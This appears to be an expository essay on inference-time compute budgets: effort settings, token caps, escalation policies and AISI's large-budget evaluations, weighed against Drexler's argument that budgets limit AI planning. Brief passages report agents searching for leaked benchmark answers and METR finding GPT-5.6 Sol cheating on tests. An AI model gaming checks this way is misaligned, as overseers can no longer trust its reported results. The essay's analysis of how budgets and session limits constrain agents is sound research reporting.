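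Budget forcing, introduced with the open model s1 in early 2025, controls the length of a single line of reasoning from outside the model. The model normally produces a marker when it has finished reasoning and is ready to answer. If the reasoning reaches a set limit, the surrounding software inserts the marker, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. If the model produces the marker too soon, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues, often by rechecking its work. On AIME problems, accuracy rose as the researchers increased s1's average reasoning from about 500 to about 8,000 tokens.

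Budget forcing also shows that a reasoning model can have a fixed budget. If the software sets the minimum and maximum to the same number, every question gets the same amount of reasoning. Gwern's argument suggests that few owners would want this.

### o3 and the price of a puzzle

The most expensive early demonstration came in December 2024, when OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of o3. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but GPT-4o had managed only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two budgets on a set of 100 unpublished puzzles:

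| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes | 87.5% |

Both rows work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the larger budget paid for more attempts of the same length. It used about 170 times as many tokens to gain 11.8 points, or roughly five points per tenfold increase in tokens. The larger budget would be the better buy only if a solved puzzle were worth more than $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

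The larger runs used 170 times the tokens but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many attempts ran in parallel. Limiting a service's running time therefore only weakly limits how much computing it uses, which matters for a proposal that relies on limits to both time and resources.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize later revised its dollar figures twice, although the number of tokens stayed the same. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles, which implies about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the much higher price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that this raised the estimate for a puzzle at the larger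 budget from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the $4,560 in the table.

The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, which OpenAI had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% with a low amount of computing and 53% with a medium amount.

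The cost of reaching the original score has since fallen sharply. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the same kind of puzzle, and on a harder second series, at a negligible cost per puzzle. As Drexler expected, accuracy on these puzzles is now close to its ceiling, and a buyer has no reason to pay for a thousand attempts at one.

ARC Prize had meanwhile moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% at a total cost of about $19,000, using software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. With simpler software that preserved only the model's own notes, the best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. In both versions, the runs with the most reasoning cost less in total than those with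 none, so more reasoning per move can reduce the total cost when it saves enough work later.

### Uneven gains and unpredictable costs

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's scores typically level off as its reasoning time increases. Where they level off depends heavily on the task. Balachandran and colleagues tested nine models, five of them reasoning models, on eight kinds of problem. On logic puzzles that require satisfying many conditions at once, GPT-4o averaged 13% and o1 averaged 89%. On questions about where objects lie relative to one another on a map described in words, GPT-4o scored 66% and o1 scored 84%. The two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the comparison is only a rough measure of what longer reasoning contributes.

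The same study measured how token use and accuracy changed as problems got harder. When the task was to find a meeting time that suited everyone's calendar and other constraints, the reasoning models used more and more tokens as the constraints tightened and held their accuracy fairly well. When the task was to find the shortest route through a set of cities, token use stopped growing after the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy fell steeply. All the reasoning models also did worse on chemistry and biology questions than on physics, despite using more tokens on them.

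Repeated sampling had a similar limit. The researchers gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at the route problems, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer. On easy problems, its success rate rose from 42% to 95%, close to that of the newer o1, but on hard problems it barely improved.

Longer reasoning was not reliably better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on the 2025 AIME, but DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Sometimes a model wrote more because it was stuck. OpenAI's o1 tended to write less on the questions it answered correctly on all five attempts.

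Balachandran and colleagues also found that token use varied widely when they gave the same model the same question repeatedly. On many of the science questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token counts varied by thousands between attempts, even when all five answers were correct. The researchers call this "cost nondeterminism" and regard it as a new problem that came with reasoning models. Bai and colleagues later found a much larger spread, up to thirtyfold, among coding agents.

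This variation makes it hard to set a tight budget even for a single, well-understood question. A limit near the average would cut off many runs that would have succeeded, but one high enough to let nearly all of them finish leaves most runs with spare tokens, which weaken Drexler's argument.

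## Reasoning effort settings and whether they limit spending

Token use varies so much that AI companies now rarely ask customers to pick a number of reasoning tokens. Instead, they offer a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that makes the same model use less or more inference compute. Levels are easier to choose than numbers, but customers still don't know the most a task could cost.

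### What the setting does

Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most of the company's models default to high. The level affects the model's reasoning, tool calls and visible text. Anthropic recommends low for simple jobs, and xhigh for agent work that runs for more than half an hour and uses millions of tokens. Max does not limit token use. With Claude Fable 5.2, raising the level to high provides most of the gain in ability, and max costs more than xhigh, "often for only a small gain".

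Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI offers up to seven effort levels, from none to max, and its models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. A separate pro mode does more work per answer at any effort level, and OpenAI bills for all of that work. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models adjust their reasoning to each request's complexity by default, and developers can set a level to control this.

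All three companies therefore sell flexible reasoning budgets. In 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* feature let developers set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, which the model didn't always use up. But Fable 5.2 and some other recent models return an error if a developer tries to set this limit, and Anthropic tells developers to choose an effort level instead.

### Hard caps and advisory budgets

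A hard cap on output tokens cuts the response off, even if the model is still reasoning. Google notes that its cap doesn't change how much reasoning the model attempts. A customer who sets the cap too low may therefore pay for the reasoning and get no answer. OpenAI warns of this too and recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

The experiments in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) enforced a hard cap on each whole task rather than on each call. Before each call, a ledger counts the prompt, reserves enough for the longest permitted reply, and blocks the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. An input token counts as about a sixth of an output token, in line with their prices. Suppose a task has a budget of 10,000 output tokens and each reply may use up to 4,000. A 12,000-token prompt counts as 2,000, so the first call needs 6,000 and goes ahead. If it uses all 6,000, 4,000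 remain. The next prompt is longer because it includes the first reply, so the second call needs more than 6,000 and the ledger blocks it.

Anthropic's task budgets, which show the model a countdown, are less strict. As the countdown falls, the model reasons less. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may decline the task or attempt only part of it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, and to start with an amount that would cover 99% of them. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves nearly every run with spare tokens. If a developer's software summarizes the record of a long run partway through, the countdown also resets to the full amount unless the developer supplies the number of tokens left.

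A strict cap does not have to leave work half finished. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, gave agents hard limits on output tokens and tool calls and made their search narrower as the limits approached. The model scores each unfinished line of work by its progress, *V*. The chance of continuing a line is proportional to

*V*^(1/*r*)

where *r* is the fraction left of whichever budget is closer to running out. Take two lines with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. At the start, *r* is 1 and the system picks the better line two times in three. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and it picks the better line 94% of the time. On questions that required several searches, this method with a small budget beat a method that ran separate attempts in parallel with four times as much.

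### What higher effort costs

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured what buyers get for a higher effort level. They compare effort to a credence good, the economic term for a purchase such as a car repair, where the customer can't tell even afterwards how much of the work was necessary. Buyers whose run succeeds can't tell whether a lower level would have succeeded too.

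The researchers tested eight models, three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and four with openly available weights. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and the GPQA science questions, need only one model call per attempt. The other two test agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs, of which the researchers used 44. They gave the models ten attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA question. The study's main limitation is that they could afford only one run per agent task at each effort level. The highest level they tested for the OpenAI and Anthropic models was xhigh, because max cost too much.

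To isolate the cost of effort, the researchers looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where more effort could not improve the success rate. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $0.27 per SWE-Bench Pro task at low effort and $1.24 at xhigh. On Terminal-Bench, its cost rose 2.5-fold, and the cost of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose threefold.

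Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, while its input charges grew three and a half times, from $0.17 to $0.60. This is roughly what one would expect when every call includes the whole record so far. In a separate set of 113 programming tasks with four runs each, input made up at least 69% of the cost at every effort level.

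Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a multiplier on computing than a ceiling. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's multiplier from low to xhigh was about 4.5. At that rate, a task that takes 2,000 tokens at low would take 9,000 at xhigh, and one that takes 50,000 would take 225,000. A ceiling of 60,000 tokens would stop the large task but not affect the small one. This fits OpenAI's description of its models as using fewer tokens on simple tasks within a level. They still use several times more on those tasks than they would at a lower level. The multiplier is only approximate because it differs greatly between models and tasks. On one set of repairs, DeepSeek's model cost less at max than at high.

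Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On one set of agent tasks, GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning. Turning reasoning off eliminated the reasoning charges, but the input cost grew twelvefold, and the total cost was 4.58 times the total at low effort. Developers therefore can't assume that the lowest setting minimizes the computing used on a task.

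The researchers also counted the user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, which raised GPT-5.6-sol's cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62 per repair. The higher figure applies only if the user does nothing else while the agent works. Users therefore have a strong reason to choose lower effort when they wait for the agent, but not when they leave it running overnight.

### What higher effort buys

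Higher effort usually raised the overall success rate, but the size of the increase varied widely. The SWE-Bench Pro row in the table uses a corrected version of the test because the original left copies of the answers where agents could find them, and agents looked for them more often at higher effort.

| Model and test | Low effort | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME | 75.7% | 96.7% |
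| GPT-5.6-luna, Terminal-Bench | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrected SWE-Bench Pro | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | 77.5% | 73.0% |

These totals hide losses on individual tasks. On GPQA, Inkling, one of the open models, solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest levels.

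Much of this could be luck. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at any effort level and is run once at each of two levels, it will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. The programming tasks with four runs each also showed losses, but at rates close to what chance would produce, so Sun and colleagues don't claim that extra effort made those tasks harder. Their evidence does show that a buyer who pays for more effort may lose successes that a lower level would have produced.

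More computing can also reduce accuracy when the surrounding software uses it badly. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models caps of one, two and four times the allowance for a single answer. With the double cap on 100 programming problems, each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the sample tests. Across the five models, this gained 31 correct answers and lost none. With the quadruple cap, each model wrote three programs and then chose among them. This gained 18 correct answers and lost 61. The choosing step often returned nothing, and keeping the first available program in those cases turned an accuracy loss of 8.6 percentage points into a gain of 3.6 at the same cost.

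### Starting low and escalating

Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy. The system first tries each task at the lowest effort, and a program or person outside the model checks the result. If the check fails, the system starts again at the highest effort. Let the low attempt cost *c*ₗ and succeed with probability *p*, and let the high attempt cost *c*ₕ. The average cost is

*c*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ

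Trying low effort first and retrying failures at high effort is cheaper than always using high effort if *c*ₗ is less than *p* × *c*ₕ, where *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ are the costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt and *p* is the probability that the low-effort attempt succeeds. If those costs are $0.27 and $1.24, the low-effort attempt has to succeed at least 22% of the time. Both figures come from tasks that both effort levels solved, and failed attempts may cost more.

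The researchers calculated the results from existing runs. Escalation succeeded at least as often as constant top effort for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73% to 84% and cut its cost by 30%. But it increased the cost for four of the eight models there, including by 88% for DeepSeek.

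Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt at all. To separate this from the effect of effort, the researchers compared three policies on the 113 programming tasks, each with a second attempt only after a failure. For GPT-5.6-sol, the results were:

| Effort on first and second attempts | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
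| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Escalation is good value here, but the most expensive policy succeeds most often. It costs $2.25 more than escalation and raises the success rate by 3.1 percentage points, which justifies the extra cost if a solved task is worth more than about $70, as many programming jobs are. When the work is valuable, a company with a reliable check may therefore do best to use the highest effort from the start, which is consistent with the earlier toy model of the best budget.

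Many tasks have no reliable way to check the answer, so it would be useful if models could choose the right effort level in advance. The researchers gave each model the task description and told it to pick the lowest level that would work. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

Escalating from low to high effort fits Drexler's argument better than using high effort for every task. Easy tasks finish with little compute, and a person or system outside the model decides when to grant more. The budget is still elastic, because the hardest tasks use compute for both the low-effort and high-effort attempts.

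### Putting a price on tokens in training

A learned length penalty works during training, before any customer chooses a setting. In a simple version, the model's reward for an attempt is

*R* = *s* − *λn*

where *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *n* is the number of tokens and *λ* is the price of a token. If *λ* is 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens cost 0.1. Training then favours longer reasoning only where it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The model keeps this tendency after training, although nothing enforces it.

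Sun and colleagues describe two recent models whose developers penalized computing in this way. Kimi K3's developers penalized it for exceeding a token budget for each problem, and in agent tasks they counted the tokens in its tool calls as well as its reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a penalty per token and an effort value on a continuous scale. The penalty was presumably smaller at higher effort.

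The two designs create different incentives. If a penalty starts only above a threshold, training does nothing to discourage waste below it. A penalty on every token discourages waste everywhere, which is closer to the price that Drexler suggested developers could set. But when developers train a model for a range of effort values, they offer a range of such prices instead of a single one, and a buyer who wants more computing can choose a low one.

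A user can also change how much a model reasons without touching the setting. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3 on six programming tasks. With ordinary instructions, the model used a median of 55 reasoning tokens. Asking it to consider several approaches raised its reasoning about 17-fold, and asking it to think deeply raised it about 15-fold. All 72 runs in the main test succeeded, so the extra reasoning made no difference to the results. The amounts were small, and Kimi K3 still wasted fewer tokens than the previous generation. Even so, a model that normally reasons briefly may reason for longer when a request is worded differently.

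### Budgets that hold on average

A company with thousands of tasks may not care what each one uses, as long as the total stays within its budget. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, write this as a mathematical problem. For each question *x*, a policy *π* chooses an amount of computing *π(x)*. The aim is to make average accuracy as high as possible while average cost stays within *B*:

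maximize E[Acc(*x*, *π(x)*)] subject to E[C(*π(x)*)] ≤ *B*

Here E is the average over all questions. The solution is to choose a weight *λ* on cost and give each question *x* the amount of compute *b* that maximizes Acc(*x*, *b*) − *λ*C(*b*). As *λ* rises, average cost falls or stays the same, so a computer can quickly find a value of *λ* that roughly meets the budget.

Suppose a system has three questions to answer. For each one, it can generate 1, 4 or 10 answers and take a vote among them, but it can generate only 12 answers in total, an average of 4 per question. The accuracies below are illustrative.

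| Question | 1 answer | 4 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Responsive | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Beyond the model | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With four answers for each question, average accuracy is 53.7%. Now suppose each question's score is its accuracy minus two percentage points per answer, and each question gets the number of answers that scores highest. The easy question gets one answer, because it scores 95 − 2 = 93 with one and 96 − 8 = 88 with four. The responsive question gets ten, because it scores 38 with one, 52 with four and 60 with ten. The impossible question gets one. The total is still 12 answers, but average accuracy rises to 60%.

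The system has to guess which kind of question it has received. Zhai and colleagues trained a small program to do this from features such as a question's length, using questions for which they had already measured the benefit of extra answers. With an average budget of two answers per question, the older model DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% on competition mathematics, compared with 51.7% when every question got exactly two. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a vote between two answers can't improve on the first if ties go to the earlier one, so the second answers in the uniform policy were wasted. A rule of thumb for allocating the answers scored 52.5%.

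The program's mistakes can also push average use over the target, *B*. Zhai and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the error rate times the difference between the largest and smallest budgets. With errors on 9% of questions and budgets from 1 to 16 answers, average use can exceed the target by at most 1.35 answers per question. In the test, it stayed below the target, at 1.87.

Prices do not always give such smooth control. If every task has the same value and cost, a price admits either all of them or none. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' costs, reports a similar jump. It compared a hard gate with a soft penalty on spending, using a budget of half the expected cost. As the penalty varied, the system went from completing little within budget to completing everything over budget. The gate almost always kept spending within the budget, but no intermediate penalty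 did.

An average budget also puts almost no limit on any single task. If 1,000 questions share an average budget of four answers and each needs at least one, a system could give one answer to each of 999 questions and 3,001 to the last, about 750 times its share, and still meet the average exactly. Zhai and colleagues prevent this by allowing no more than 16 answers per question. Anyone who relies on a budget to restrict what an AI system can plan during a task also needs a limit on that task.

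## What larger budgets buy: the AI Security Institute's tests and the research runs of 2026

Hard tasks can use far more tokens than most tests have allowed. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on runs with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that a low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

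### How the tests worked

The main experiment ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are software tests. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical questions, and replies are graded against doctors' criteria.

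The researchers added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models. One test has 71 short exercises in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

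The researchers then calculated how the score depends on the budget. For attempt *i*, let *sᵢ* be the best score it reached and *κᵢ* the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. With a budget of *t* tokens, the attempt counts as

*Sᵢ(t)* = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The cumulative success curve is the average of *Sᵢ(t)* over all attempts. Suppose a model attempts a problem five times. Three attempts succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens, and the other two fail. The curve is zero below 200,000 tokens, then rises to 20% at 200,000, 40% at 900,000 and 60% at 4 million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate of the success rate at every smaller budget.

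The curve somewhat overstates success rates, because an attempt gets credit if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

### How compaction extends a run

The smallest context window among these models was 200,000 tokens, so a run of several million depends on context compaction. In these tests, the model summarized earlier turns whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

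A rough calculation shows how much this can extend a run. If each summary leaves a record of 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, the record takes 60 calls to grow back to 130,000. The software resends the record with every call, so the model reads about 70,000 tokens per call on average, or 4.2 million over the 60 calls. AISI's budgets count input as well as output, so a limit of 10 million tokens covers about two of these cycles and a limit of 100 million covers about 24. Each cycle adds 120,000 tokens of new material, so the longest runs could contain nearly 3 million, about 14 times what fits in the window.

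A summary leaves out information, and the model cannot recover it unless it saved it elsewhere. Agents on the software tests can keep notes in files, but a model answering Humanity's Last Exam had no tools and had to rely on the summary alone.

How a system preserves its earlier work can matter more than how many tokens it gets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games with the official software, which discards the model's reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old context. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compaction.

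The context window used to limit how long a single run could pursue one line of work, however much the owner was willing to pay. Compaction largely removes that limit, so the main limit is now the token budget. Developers can still keep sessions short and erase the record between them, as one LessWrong reader proposed in the discussion of Drexler's services, but they now have to choose to do so.

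### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the budget that published tests usually allow with its score at their own limit. The table gives the average gain across the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | AISI's limit, tokens | Average gain |
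|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are very uncertain because their margins of error are almost as large as the gains. On FrontierMath, one problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about 1.4 problems. Some of these public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't. People usually can't give a model this feedback when they don't already know the answer to their question.

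The two smallest gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, every model leveled off within 16,000 tokens, and millions more added almost nothing. Drexler's expectation of small budgets holds for this kind of task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain is small because the usual budget is already 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the research, finds that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

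The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench came from a small increase in budget, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase, so the gain corresponds to roughly nine points per tenfold increase, close to the ten points assumed in the toy model of the best budget. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at AISI's limit.

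Not every run used its full token limit. Without feedback, 94% of the FrontierMath runs and 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs were stopped by a check for repetition. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of the runs without feedback used up their tokens. The repetition check is a good example of the kind of economy Drexler had in mind, because it ends a run once using more tokens has become pointless. But it detects waste only when the model keeps repeating the same answer.

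The researchers also compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. At AISI's limits, splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Ten runs began to outscore one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam, or 22,000 per run. On FrontierMath they needed more than 9 million, because each run takes nearly a million tokens to make progress.

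Splitting a long run into short ones helped newer models less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison covers few models and only 12 problems, but if the pattern holds, a rule that keeps every session short will limit models more and more as they improve.

Extra checking during a task doesn't always help either. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash review its work after every two steps on tasks in simulated apps, where it could not undo its actions. Its success rate fell from 49% to 34%, while the average cost rose from two cents to three.

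### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

On agent tests, average success tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains this trend by looking at individual tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little between runs. Its chance of success therefore stays near zero at small budgets, climbs over a fairly narrow range and then flattens out. Different tasks in a test require very different numbers of tokens, so averaging across them produces the smooth trend. If ten tasks require 10,000 tokens, 30,000, 90,000 and so on, each tripling of the budget brings one more task within reach and adds ten percentage points to the score.

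On a single task, a token budget below the threshold achieves almost nothing, and raising it far above the threshold adds little. An owner who knew the threshold would set the budget just above it, much as Drexler expected, but an owner who doesn't know it has to allow enough tokens in case the task turns out to be harder.

The time a task takes a person gives a rough idea of where the threshold lies. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens required rose with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. This means that a task that takes a person twice as long needs between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

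AISI illustrates the trend with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are best read as very approximate, because a thousandfold rise in tokens for a 60-fold rise in time is steeper than the exponent implies. Results vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and hacking. Still, AISI counted the run that used the fewest tokens for each task, which suggests that much of the increase comes from the work itself rather than from wasted tokens.

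*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, separates two developments that people often confuse. A buyer may pay for more computing on the same task, or may give the agent a larger task, which would need more computing even if nobody were trying to improve the result. An agent that writes a large program must output at least a concise version of the code, whereas a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token.

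Drexler's argument holds up better for larger tasks than for extra compute on the same task. A week's work that uses a week's worth of tokens has no obvious surplus, but even a small fraction of that budget could be enough for a good deal of planning.

Measured ability therefore depends on the budget. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses a stricter version with an 80% success rate. On its hacking exercises, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend in time horizons over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so tests with a low limit understated the pace of progress.

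The Last Ones shows that a low token limit can conceal what a model is able to do. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a strict limit of 10 million would have prevented every success. Such a limit would probably also prevent a lot of legitimate work of similar length, so a company that sells that work is unlikely to impose it.

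### What newer models do with the tokens

McFadyen and colleagues looked at whether more efficient models reduce these budgets, and they treated this question separately from two other kinds of improvement. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. For those tasks, they measured how many output tokens a solution took and how often the model succeeded.

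Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking exercises, the improvement was clearly greatest on the hardest tasks. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on every test except HealthBench.

Token savings were less consistent. Newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of the six tests, but showed no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern was similar on tasks that every model could solve, so it isn't simply a result of newer models solving harder tasks. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

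These results fit what Drexler conceded in 2023 about efficiency and demand. Newer models often need fewer tokens for tasks that older models could already do, but they also make it worth using millions of tokens on tasks that were previously hopeless. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than hacking tests typically allowed.

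Since the study, Anthropic has released Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8% on a revised version of Terminal-Bench and 91.9% in a mode that hands parts of the work to subagents. More computing still helped at that level, though there was little room left for improvement.

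Buntz also reports that cheating has made performance on long tasks harder to measure. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had examined. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. It considers neither figure reliable. A model may therefore use some of the tokens in a long run to find a way around the task, and an automatic checker may accept the result.

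### Proofs that took hours or days

A mathematical proof is a very narrow result, because the statement is exact and the work is done when the argument holds. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step. AI systems settled many open problems this way in 2026, and their developers' disclosures about the computing used ranged from a dollar figure to nothing.

The largest collection came from OpenAI in October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave a model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure and used computing equivalent to an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, though the amount varied between results.

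The three-hour figure is hard to convert into tokens or dollars. ChatGPT Pro does extra work on each answer, and, as with the o3 puzzle runs, time is a poor measure of computation when attempts run in parallel. The average also describes successes. If all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Some results, including a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the usual procedure, so the most famous problems may have taken much longer.

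OpenAI disclosed more than companies usually do. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, but withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

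In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI puts the cost of the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each, at its GPT-5.6 Sol rates. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, found the solutions. OpenAI did not specify whether the $2,000 includes failed attempts. People and the model later wrote the manuscripts, and the model translated the arguments into Lean. OpenAI describes this work as separate from finding the solutions.

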